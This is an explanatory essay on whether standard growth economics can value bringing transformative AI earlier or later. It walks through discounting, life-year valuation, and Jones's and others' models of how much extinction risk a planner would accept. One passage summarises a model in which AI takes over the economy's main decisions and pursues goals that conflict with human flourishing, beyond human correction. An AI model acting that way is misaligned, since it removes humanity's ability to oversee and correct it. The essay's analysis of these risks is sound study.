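# Whether standard economic growth models can evaluate speeding up or delaying transformative AI

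## The question, and the economics needed to follow it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but governments and companies can speed it up or delay it. They can subsidise or tax data centres, approve new models quickly or slowly, or agree among themselves to hold back, an option much debated in 2026. To choose between a policy that would bring transformative AI a year earlier and one that would bring it a year later, they need to estimate the value of the change in timing.

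Economists normally value a road or a research budget by predicting how much richer it will make people, giving less weight to gains that come later, and adding up the weighted gains. It is much less clear that this method gives the right answer about whether to speed up or delay transformative AI, and readers need to know how the method works to follow that dispute.

### From machines and workers to a growth path

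A growth model is a set of equations that derives the path of output from capital, labour and technology. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, explain the basic version for readers from outside economics. Output Y depends on the stock of capital K (machines, buildings) and the quantity of labour L. Technology multiplies the usefulness of each, by a factor A for capital and B for labour:

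Y = F(AK, BL)

Doubling both inputs doubles output, but adding machines to a fixed workforce raises output by less and less. A second lorry, for example, adds little to a firm with one driver. Saving and investment alone therefore cannot keep incomes rising for ever. Growth eventually stops unless B, the technology that makes each worker more productive, keeps rising. If B grows by 2 percent a year, the population stays constant and people save enough for capital to grow at the same rate, output also grows by 2 percent a year. The resulting curve of income over time is called the growth path.

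Income per person at the technological frontier has grown by roughly two percent a year. Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, describes US income per person as rising very steadily at about that rate since 1870, and Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the cumulative increase at about eighteenfold. The simplest models assume this growth without explaining it. Trammell and Korinek concede that its empirical causes "remain highly uncertain".

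*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), the later version of their survey, defines transformative AI more narrowly than above, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Once a machine can drive the second lorry, labour no longer limits capital accumulation. Economists have modelled outcomes ranging from slower growth to explosive growth.

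### From a growth path to one number

A growth path is a curve, and a decision needs a number. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review of the UK government's appraisal rules, give the usual conversion. The analyst takes the net benefit in each future year t, that is, benefits minus costs, and divides:

present value = net benefit in year t / (1 + r)^t

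The answer is the sum over all years, and it depends heavily on r, the discount rate. At the 3.5 percent rate in the Treasury's current guidance, a £1,000 benefit thirty years from now is worth £356 today.

Part of that markdown reflects the expectation that people will be richer later, when an extra pound will do them less good. To say how much less, economists use a utility function, which translates consumption c into welfare. The common form is

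u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η), or, when η = 1, u(c) = ū + log c

The parameter η is the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. (Jones writes it as γ, the Treasury as µ.) With log utility (η = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. With η = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the first doubling adds half a unit of welfare, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so growth can never add more than one unit in total. The choice between the two hardly matters for growth of a few percent, but it matters enormously for the growth that transformative AI might bring.

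The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all, on a scale where death is zero. It cancels out when we compare outcomes in which the same people live equally long and differ only in what they consume, but not when a policy changes who survives.

The other part of the markdown is pure time preference, ρ, the rate at which welfare itself gets less weight because it comes later. Philosophers tend to object to it. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, sets it at zero, as did the economists Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod. He cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to someone else. Officials tend to use a small positive rate.

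Putting the two parts together gives the discount rule:

r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. At consumption c, an extra pound adds c^(−η) to welfare, so if consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra pound falls at rate ηg. The discount rate is ηg plus time preference. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) uses η = 1 and g = 2 percent, so ηg is 2 percent. It adds 0.5 percent for pure time preference and 1 percent as an allowance for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5 percent.

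Freeman and Groom would change most of these numbers. They recommend growth of 1.5 percent and curvature of 1.25, subtract half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, and get just under 1.9 percent. They round this to 2 after checking it against bond yields, a survey and international guidelines, then add one percentage point for the risk of an ordinary project. At their rate of 3 percent, the £1,000 in thirty years counts as about £412, and one should expect disagreements of this size when evaluating a project such as a road.

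The discount rate r depends on the growth path because its formula includes the growth rate g. With 10 percent growth, the Treasury's formula gives a rate of 11.5 percent. The rule is also meant only for valuing small changes to a path that is otherwise settled. When a policy alters the path itself, it is safer to calculate everyone's utility in every year of each possible path, weight it by ρ alone, and compare the totals. Economists call the imagined decision-maker who picks the policy with the highest total the social planner. For the largest and "transformational" projects, Freeman and Groom similarly recommend explicit welfare analysis and less reliance on a central schedule of rates.

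### Putting lives and catastrophes into the sum

Transformative AI might bring cures as well as income, or it might kill people, and a path of consumption doesn't directly show either effect. To compare a year of life with consumption, economists need to give it a monetary value, which they estimate from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* gives an example in which 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death and would each pay $900 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, and this amount is called the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses estimates of this kind, which value small reductions in risk rather than any particular person's life.

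Dividing the value of a statistical life by the years a person has left gives the value of a statistical life year, which is what people are willing to pay, across many small risks, for one expected year of life. Jones starts from about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left and gets $250,000 a year, roughly six times yearly consumption per person. *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reports a US health department range of $282,000 to $1.5 million, so the value is uncertain by a factor of about five even without considering AI.

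In Jones's model, the ratio of six corresponds exactly to u(c) / (u′(c) × c). The numerator is the utility of a year alive. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts it to money, and dividing by c expresses it in years of consumption. The ratio rises with income whenever η is 1 or more, slowly with log utility (η = 1) and linearly when η = 2. Richer people give up more consumption for the same year of life because the consumption means less to them. The Treasury discounts health at only 1.5 percent for a similar reason. It leaves out the term for rising incomes because an extra year of life is no less welcome when people are richer. A health benefit worth £1,000 in thirty years counts as £640 today, while the same amount of money counts as £356.

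An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of nearly all future value, needs one more piece of notation. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Add up the hazard over a period and call the total H. The probability of catastrophe during the period is then

1 − e^(−H)

Jones works through a hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years. H is then 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 33 percent. The probability is less than 40 percent because the hazard in later years matters only if the world has survived the earlier ones. Spreading the hazard differently over time doesn't change the probability if H stays the same. For example, ten years at 2 percent followed by forty years at half a percent also give an H of 0.4 and a 33 percent chance of disaster.

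A constant hazard has the same effect as time preference in the planner's sum. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that nobody will be around to enjoy the benefits, each year of delay reduces their expected value by about 1 percent. The Treasury can therefore include its allowance for catastrophe in the discount rate, though that allowance covers natural disasters and other disruptions well short of extinction. This method works as long as the policy under appraisal doesn't change the hazard. If it does, the analyst has to model the hazard separately on each path, because a fixed allowance misses the effect.

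### Four things that "faster" can mean

People who argue about faster AI progress often have different changes in mind. Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. He then distinguishes actions by how they change the curve. An *advancement* slides it to the left. A *speed-up* squeezes it horizontally, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A *gain* lifts it by a fixed amount at every date, and an *enhancement* raises it by a fixed proportion.

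Ord's curve measures value, but growth models start from income, so it helps to redo the exercise in dollars. We can use Clancy's round figure of $90,000 for US output per person, growing at 2 percent a year.

A level gain is a one-off rise in income that persists after growth returns to its old rate. In Clancy's example, growth is 2.1 percent for one year and 2 percent every year after. Output per person ends the first year $90 higher than it would have been and stays 0.1 percent higher from then on. If utility is logarithmic, a fixed percentage increase in income adds a fixed amount of welfare, so a level gain is also a gain in Ord's sense.

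An advancement of one year moves the whole future path a year earlier. People have next year's $91,800 now and reach every later milestone a year sooner. While growth is steady at 2 percent, this is indistinguishable from a level gain of 2 percent. Clancy's $90 likewise equals an advancement of about 18 days.

With a permanently higher growth rate, the lead grows over time. If growth is 2.1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, people are only 0.1 percent richer after the first year, but 10.3 percent richer after a century. On a steady path this is Ord's speed-up, because people would get through about 105 years of ordinary growth in 100 years.

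The last possibility, an earlier start to a new growth regime, is closest to the policy question. Suppose that transformative AI will lift growth from 2 to 10 percent (the figure Jones uses for illustration), and that a policy brings the change in year 10 instead of year 11. For the first ten years, growth is 2 percent with or without the policy. In year 11, the policy makes growth 10 percent instead of 2 percent, so income per person ends the year at about $120,700 instead of $111,900. Income then stays 7.8 percent higher than it would have been without the policy for as long as the new regime lasts.

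| Change | Lead after 1 year | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gain: 2.1% growth for one year, then 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Advancement: the whole 2% path one year earlier | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Higher growth rate: 2.1% for ever | 0.1% | 2% | 10.3% |
| New regime: 10% growth from year 10, not year 11 | 0 | 7.8% | 7.8% |

A one-year advancement and a permanent increase of 0.1 percentage points in the growth rate produce about the same gain at year 20. By year 100, the gain from the higher growth rate is five times as large as the gain from the advancement.

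An advancement and a level gain differ in value once growth stops being steady. Suppose income per person grows at 2 percent a year until it reaches $900,000, after about 116 years, and then stays there. A 2 percent level gain still adds $18,000 per person every year on the plateau, while a one-year advancement adds nothing there because it only brought people to the plateau a year early. With log utility and no time preference, each change adds about 2.3 units of welfare per person by the time income reaches the plateau. After a thousand years, the level gain has added nearly 20 units and the advancement still only 2.3. Heavy discounting hides this difference. On the Treasury's schedule, for example, a pound in year 116 counts for about 3p. An analyst who discounts lightly, or not at all, has to know whether a policy produces an advancement or a level gain.

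If transformative AI was coming anyway, a policy that hurried it along changed only its arrival date. A worse mistake under the new regime is therefore to credit that policy with the whole gap between a world that has the technology and a world stuck at 2 percent growth. Ord makes this point about speed-ups in general. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever began it first probably brought it forward and did not cause it. Summarising his chapter in *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*, he adds that talk of "speed-ups" often conflates two concepts, and that people mainly have advancements in mind.

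In the example with 10 percent growth, starting a year early brings each later level of income forward by only nine and a half months, because the economy enters the fast regime with one year less of ordinary growth behind it. We can't tell from any of these figures whether the end of the path stays where it was or comes earlier too. According to Ord, this can determine whether an advancement is good or bad.

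Writers take four main positions on the value of transformative AI arriving a year earlier or later. Some think ordinary growth accounting is enough to estimate it, and others think it is enough once the risk of catastrophe is included. A third group would measure the value by the effect on the lives of people now alive, and a fourth argues that earlier arrival may add nothing over the whole future. They disagree about which growth path to assume, what output and discount rates measure, and whether delay lowers the total risk.

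## The case for valuing AI progress with ordinary growth accounting

The first of the four positions holds that economists already have the tools they need, and that even a cautious use of them shows that delay is very expensive. The argument is that an improvement in technology reaches almost everybody and lasts for decades, so its total value can be enormous even when no single person would notice it. Anyone who proposes to hold technology back therefore has to show a benefit of comparable size.

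### What a small acceleration is worth

Clancy quantified this in April 2026. He started from the level gain described earlier, in which a single year of 2.1 percent growth leaves Americans $90 richer on average. Across 340 million people, that is $30.6 billion in the first year and in every later year. The average American is about 40 and might retire at 65, so Clancy counts 25 years of gains and gets $765 billion.

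Clancy then adds the value of health gains. US life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades, and he assumes that technology drives most of the rise. Going from 2 to 2.1 percent growth speeds up progress by 5 percent, so he raises that year's health gain by 5 percent as well. Each person gets an extra 0.005 years of life, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 per year of life, the bottom of the US health department's range, this is worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion in total. Income and health gains together come to about $1.2 trillion.

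At the top of the department's range, the health gain alone would be worth $2.55 trillion. Some of Clancy's other simplifications raise the estimate and others lower it. He holds the $90 fixed although it would grow with the economy, leaves out everyone not yet born, and doesn't discount. His fuller model corrects all three and allows for changes in population. With its default settings, it also gives $1.2 trillion. The web version, Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), projects income and life expectancy over 300 years with and without the boost. Users can change the growth rate, the health gain, the value of a life year and the interest rate.

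The fuller model also changes what the total means. Many philosophers object to adding up small welfare gains across millions of people, and Clancy tries to avoid doing so. His *What is progress worth?* compares two futures. In one, the government adopts the policy and progress speeds up for a year. In the other, the government doesn't adopt the policy but pays people cash each year, in amounts that leave them as well off as the policy would have. The value of the policy is the sum the government would have to invest today, at market interest rates, to fund those payments.

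This method avoids having to compare one person's happiness with another's. It still involves ethical choices, since the interest rate determines how much future people count. The method also relies on compensating people who lose out, and no transfer can compensate people for a policy that kills them. The benchmark therefore works for small changes in prosperity but not for extinction.

### From progress in general to an AI pause

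Clancy's article is about progress in general and doesn't discuss a pause. He has in mind policies such as more research funding, wider access to clinical trial data and more housing in innovative cities. He leads a philanthropic fund that will spend at least $120 million over three years on such aims, according to Open Philanthropy's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance and Growth Fund*. In June 2026, Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, applied the calculation to AI pauses.

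To make that step, we need to know how much of a year's progress a pause would remove. Clancy's $1.2 trillion is the value of 5 percent of a year's progress. If the value scales proportionally, a whole year's progress is worth about $25 trillion to Americans alone, or roughly ten months of US output. A one-year pause that removed a tenth of that year's progress would cost Americans about $2.5 trillion.

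Opponents of a pause expect AI's share to soon be much larger than a tenth. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that, according to simple growth models, AI that can substitute for human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. AI would then drive nearly all innovation, so stopping it would be like stopping all technology. The essay compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it.

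If the comparison is right, $2.5 trillion is far too low. But halting one input rarely stops everything that depends on it, at least not at once. Clancy estimated a similar loss in 2024, from halting science for a year. He reckoned that 30 percent of the value of technological progress relies directly on science and would fall by half, and that another 50 percent relies on it indirectly and would fall by a fifth. The total loss is only 25 percent of the year's progress because engineers would keep using what scientists had already discovered. During an AI pause, companies could also keep finding uses for the models they already had. The cost of the pause depends on how much progress they could make this way, which Clancy's calculation doesn't estimate.

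It also assumes that the gain persists. That is reasonable for an idea that people would otherwise have had later or not at all. It is less obviously reasonable for a pause, because researchers might make faster progress afterwards, with better chips and a backlog of ideas to try. If the economy caught up completely after five years, the lost income would fall from $765 billion to $153 billion.

Clancy specifies that the progress he values is broadly shared. If the whole $30.6 billion went instead to the richest 1 percent, each would get $9,000. Assuming they earn $900,000 each, their incomes would rise by 1 percent. With log utility, this would add about a tenth as much welfare as giving everyone $90. The cash-transfer total wouldn't reflect the difference, since compensating the losers would take $30.6 billion a year in either case.

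The change must also be small relative to the economy. An extra 0.1 percent of income is small, but the effect of transformative AI would not be. Multiplying the value of the small gain by twenty or two hundred assumes that the last dollar of gain is worth as much as the first.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that faster progress leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Clancy's income and health gains are worth $3,660 per American. People who trade money against risk at Jones's rate of $10 million per statistical life would give up that amount to avoid a 1-in-2,700 chance of death, so they would be worse off if the acceleration raised their risk of dying by more than that. Even a full year's progress, worth twenty times as much, would not justify an added risk of more than 1 in 137. These thresholds count only the lives of present-day Americans, not later generations. The trillion-dollar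 gain is large, but it doesn't outweigh the danger under every plausible estimate. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk of extinction by a percentage point can accept Clancy's arithmetic and still favour the pause.

### Compounding, and Cowen's own limit on it

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more ambitious argument for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He proposes that societies should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth, because growth compounds. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, a 2018 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he likens a well-run economy to the economist Frank Knight's Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that keeps growing for ever. Such a plant is worth a great deal to anyone who doesn't heavily discount the future. Cowen accepts discounting for a firm's cash flows but would apply a rate close to zero to people's well-being.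 He asks us to imagine that our ancestors a thousand years ago had cared little about us and had accepted growth one percentage point lower. He says we would now all live in extreme poverty. One percentage point, compounded over a thousand years, is a factor of about 21,000.

That argument concerns a permanent change in the growth rate, not a one-year pause. An opponent of the pause could use Cowen's factor of 21,000 only by showing that the pause would slow growth permanently, perhaps because a temporary ban would never be lifted. Clancy opens his article with a passage on compounding by Cowen and Patrick Collison and agrees with it, but he then shows, without relying on compounding, that a single year of slightly faster growth is worth a great deal. Cowen's low discount rate still applies to a one-year pause and makes any lasting loss more serious. It also gives more weight to Ord's objection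 that a shift in timing may add nothing if the end of the path shifts too.

Cowen's answer to the problem of adding up welfare is harder to apply to a one-year delay. A Cato Institute review of his book *Stubborn Attachments* objects that no consistent rule can turn everyone's preferences into a judgment of what society wants, a result known as Arrow's impossibility theorem. Cowen replies that over a few generations the difference in wealth becomes too large to dispute. If one society is three to five times as rich as another, he thinks it is obviously the better one. At 2 percent growth, income takes about 55 years to triple. A year's delay on that path leaves people 2 percent poorer, and whether this is worse overall depends on who loses and what they get in return.

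Cowen also limits his rule. The growth he wants to maximise must be sustainable, and he asks how to make civilisation more stable as well as how to speed up growth. A review published by AIER, an American economics institute, points out that he counts leisure and environmental amenities as part of wealth. *Book Notes Stubborn Attachments* (2018) reports that he would not let growth override what he calls "inviolable human rights". So one can't cite Cowen for the view that faster is always better. If a technology brought higher growth and a real chance of collapse, applying his principle would require estimating that chance first.

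### When faster science is also more dangerous

Clancy had tried to make such an estimate two years before his trillion-dollar article. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), he asked whether a philanthropist should want science to go faster if it will also help people engineer deadly viruses. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he had at first thought the answer was obvious, as most economists of innovation do.

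He assumes that at some point the yearly risk from engineered pandemics jumps to a higher level and stays there. He calls this period the "time of perils". Pausing science for one year would postpone it by a year, and would also postpone the benefits of science. A simple version involves a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild, each with lifetime welfare U. An extra year of peril brings a risk d that the child dies, in which case the grandchild is never born, so it costs 2dU. A year of science adds about 0.125 percent to the grandchild's lifetime welfare through higher income and 0.26 percent through longer life. The parent should therefore prefer the pause if

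2d > 0.125% + 0.26%

that is, if d is above roughly 0.2 percent a year.

In the full model, Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, while the dangers begin after 15 years. He also gives later benefits less weight, because he assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends no longer apply. With these assumptions and a realistic limit on human lifespan, the break-even risk is about 0.13 percent a year.

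To estimate the actual risk, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 170 people debated and forecast long-run dangers. He took the forecasts of up to 89 superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions, and 14 biosecurity specialists, and converted their figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 into yearly risks. The superforecasters' numbers imply extra deaths equivalent to one more pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 in 2021 every 48 years, and the specialists' imply one every two and a half years.

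| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on a dollar of science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Extra yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | about 19,000 years | about 95 years |

The returns in the second row compare a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Without a time of perils, the return would be 69. As long as pandemics kill people but do not end civilisation, faster science is worthwhile on both sets of forecasts, and the specialists' forecasts reduce its value by less than a third.

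Including the risk of extinction can change the answer. Clancy measures the value of the future beyond the present era in years of present world welfare, where one year means the welfare of everyone now alive over one year. Before counting extinction, the net benefit of a year of science is only about eleven days of this welfare with the superforecasters' numbers and eight with the specialists'. The expected loss from an extra year of peril is approximately the yearly risk of extinction multiplied by the value of everything that would have followed. The pause is therefore better if the future is worth more than 95 years with the specialists' risk, or more than about 19,000 years with the superforecasters'. A simpler model of health gains raises these thresholds to about 470 and 91,000 years, but the gap between the two groups remains.

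So whether faster science is good or bad on balance depends on whose estimate of a very small probability one accepts, and on how long and how well one expects humanity to live. Clancy considers Cowen's own guess that about ten billion people will live on Earth for centuries but not for 50,000 years. On that guess, the specialists' forecast would be a serious reason to oppose faster science, while the superforecasters' forecast would not be a primary concern. But if people in that future were ten times richer, each future year would count as much as about 2.2 present years. Cowen might then oppose faster science even on the superforecasters' forecast, if he were confident that humanity would last more than 10,000 years.

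Clancy sides with the superforecasters, with about 75 percent confidence. He notes that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Those most worried about AI were also much more worried about asteroids and volcanoes, which looks like general pessimism. He also sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and the same chance that faster science would bring defences sooner. Multiplying the 25 percent chance that he is wrong to side with the superforecasters by these two even chances, he gets about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He recommends promoting science and reducing its dangers as two separate goals.

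Clancy admits that the 6 percent isn't decisive, because the losses in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others. He doesn't calculate the expected value because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. A rough calculation suggests that the omission matters. If there is a 6 percent chance that the specialists' extinction risk applies, and we ignore any cases in which faster science lowers the risk, the threshold falls from 19,000 years to about 2,000. Plenty of people expect humanity's future to be worth more than that. They can reasonably distrust the model, as Clancy does, but they can't use it to show that the danger is negligible.

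All of this concerns biotechnology, because Clancy left out the dangers of AI on the grounds that companies, rather than the academic institutions he was studying, drive most of its progress. Transformative AI appears in his model as one of the events that would end the era in which past trends are a guide. It accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the 2 percent yearly chance of such an event. In the basic version, he assumes that pausing science doesn't change this chance. In the extinction version, science affects it only by raising the risk that everyone dies first. These assumptions make sense for evaluating a grant to improve peer review, but a pause in AI development would directly change when transformative AI arrives, and Clancy's model doesn't specify what the world would be like afterwards.

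## Growth models that include catastrophe and learning

Clancy left AI out of his calculation. Other economists have built growth models of AI that include the chance that it kills everyone. They think growth economics can analyze transformative AI as long as the model includes the harm as well as the income. Their answers depend heavily on the curvature of utility.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

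Charles Jones begins *The A.I. Dilemma* with a deliberately bare model. People can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a hazard δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to

c = c₀ × e^(gT)

and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Then the social planner switches the AI off. Growth and risk both stop, and the survivors consume c for ever. To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, when the planner chooses T.

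If N people enjoy utility u(c) for ever and the rate of pure time preference is ρ, their welfare is worth N × u(c) / ρ. Expected welfare is therefore

e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀ × e^(gT)) / ρ

Consider one more year of AI. It brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c) per person. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit adds u′(c) to welfare, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The factor N / ρ multiplies both sides and cancels. The planner should keep the AI running while the gain exceeds the cost, and stop when

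u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about six for Americans today and rises with income, so people eventually have too much to lose.

Jones sets g at 10 percent to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He tries 1 and 2 percent a year for δ, which he calls "completely made up". When δ is 1 percent, g / δ is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. With log utility (η = 1) and today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. With η = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57, after four and a half years.

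| Curvature η | Years of use | Consumption at the stop (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a hazard of 2 percent, g / δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on under any of the three curvatures. Doubling the hazard thus moves a planner with log utility from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to refusing any use of the AI. Jones thinks our uncertainty about the hazard surely covers both values.

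Curvatures between 1 and 2 give intermediate answers. With a curvature of 1.25, which Freeman and Groom recommend for British appraisals, Jones's formula gives about thirteen and a half years of use and a 13 percent risk. With 1.5, it gives eight years and an 8 percent risk.

The formula also shows why people who agree about AI's dangers could still disagree about whether to accept them. With η = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at two and a half years of consumption, and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at thirteen years of consumption, and would accept a hazard of up to only 0.8 percent for the same growth. Jones concludes that poor people have more reason to accept the risk than rich people. That holds only if the AI raises poor people's consumption as fast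 as everyone else's.

Because growth and risk both begin at the start, the rate of time preference does not affect the answer. A planner can use the stopping rule to decide how long to use AI, but not whether to start this year or next.

### Infinite income and longer lives

In Jones's second model, time passes. Consumption grows at 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, and the extinction risk is a single gamble at the moment of adoption. The planner either adopts the AI or does without it for ever. The highest acceptable risk is

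1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

When η = 2, utility in each year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones discounts at 2 percent, the sum of 1 percent for time preference net of births and 1 percent for the yearly death rate. Welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325, without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342, with it. The ratio of these two values implies a maximum acceptable risk of 4.9 percent.

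Now suppose the AI produces a singularity, which here means immediate infinite consumption. The term 1/c disappears and welfare rises to 350. The acceptable risk is still only 7.1 percent, because people were already at six-sevenths of the maximum and ordinary growth would have brought them closer to it anyway.

Log utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption gives infinite welfare, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use curvatures above 1. The two utility functions lead to opposite recommendations here only because the model extends them to incomes that nobody has ever had.

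| Curvature η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The last two columns add medical progress. Jones supposes that an AI capable of such growth would also halve the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With η = 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra consumption adds less and less to a year that is already good, whereas a longer life adds whole years, each worth nearly the full 7 units. Jones writes that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Nick Bostrom has built a model of AI timing around this gain in life expectancy.

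The mortality result is also the most sensitive to how population is treated. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so the population grows faster when people live longer, and the planner counts everybody. This effect dominates if the planner discounts very little. In one of Jones's examples, the total discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so a constant stream of welfare is worth eleven times as much with AI. The acceptable risk is then above 90 percent even with η = 3. If AI leaves mortality unchanged, lower discounting instead reduces the acceptable risk for a singularity from 2.6 to 0.9 percent, because the future at stake is given more weight.

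Jones gives another example to show that permanently faster population growth isn't essential. If a fixed number of people are born each year, a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. This result still depends on adding up years of life regardless of who lives them. Jones acknowledges that his planner regards the death of a tenth of the population as no better than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, and that many people would disagree.

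The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tested other ways of counting people. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when welfare is proportional to population and 8 percent when each additional person adds less welfare than the last. A version that uses the logarithm of population gives 36 percent. That result deserves little weight, because the model sets the starting population to one, whose logarithm is zero, and so gives the starting world the same welfare as an extinct one.

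### Much lower estimates of acceptable risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model and find that the planner should accept almost no risk. They break the danger into four events. Transformative AI arrives, it takes over the main decisions in the economy, and its goals conflict with human flourishing either from the start or later on, when nobody can correct them. If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of these events, each given the earlier steps, then

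probability of doom = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

With all four at 50 percent, the result is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner expect explosive growth only after people lose control in a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

If growth is 30 percent after the takeover and 1.75 percent without it, and the discount rate is 3 percent, a planner with log utility would accept at most a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. The limit falls to 0.28 percent with η = 1.5 and to about 0.001 percent with η = 2. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028 percent for η = 1.5, but the table has 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.) A planner with η = 1.5 would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

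These limits are far below Jones's, mostly because of how the models value life. Jones chooses the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the American figure. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, roughly as if a person could survive on a dollar a year. With η = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption. If we keep their growth and discount rates but use Jones's value of six, the acceptable risk rises to about 16 percent with η = 1.5 and 8 percent with η = 2. Higher curvature still lowers the acceptable risk, but it doesn't produce the near-zero limits by itself.

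### Waiting for the risk to fall

Jones's second model and most of Growiec and Prettner's results compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. Delaying adoption can be better than both. Suppose the extinction risk is 2 percent in Jones's second model, with η = 2, growth of 10 percent and no change in mortality. If the only alternative is never adopting the AI, the planner should adopt it, because the risk is below the 4.9 percent cutoff. But if waiting a year would bring the risk below about 1.84 percent, it is better to wait. People lose little by waiting because they go on living fairly good lives in the meantime. If the AI would also halve the death rate, they lose more, and waiting a year is better only if the risk falls below about 1.4 percent.

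Jones recognises that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. Tom Houlden has extended the model to cover this. He first lets consumption grow at 2 percent whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over the years of use. AI is less attractive when the alternative includes normal economic progress. At 10 percent growth with AI and a 1 percent hazard, the best period of use falls from 37 to 15 years with nearly logarithmic utility, and with η = 2 the planner no longer starts using the AI.

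Houlden then lets the planner pause before starting, while safety research reduces the hazard. In one version, the hazard begins at 1 percent and falls by about 10 percent for each year of waiting, so a five-year pause lowers it to 0.6 percent and a thirteen-year pause to 0.27 percent. He assumes AI raises growth to 30 percent. In his original results, pauses of these lengths were best when utility was nearly logarithmic, but with more curved utility it was best not to pause.

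In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in this last calculation. His code had stopped at a local optimum, a choice better than those close to it, and missed better choices further away. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal in cases where the original table showed none.

In a direct calculation with η = 2 and time preference of 2 percent, a planner without a pause runs the AI for about two and a half years, roughly doubling consumption and accepting a 2.4 percent risk of extinction. The best plan is to wait a little over 14 years and then run the AI for about six, which raises consumption to more than eight times today's level with a total risk of 1.5 percent. Curved utility makes people reluctant to gamble for income, but also less impatient for it, so they are more willing to wait for a safer system.

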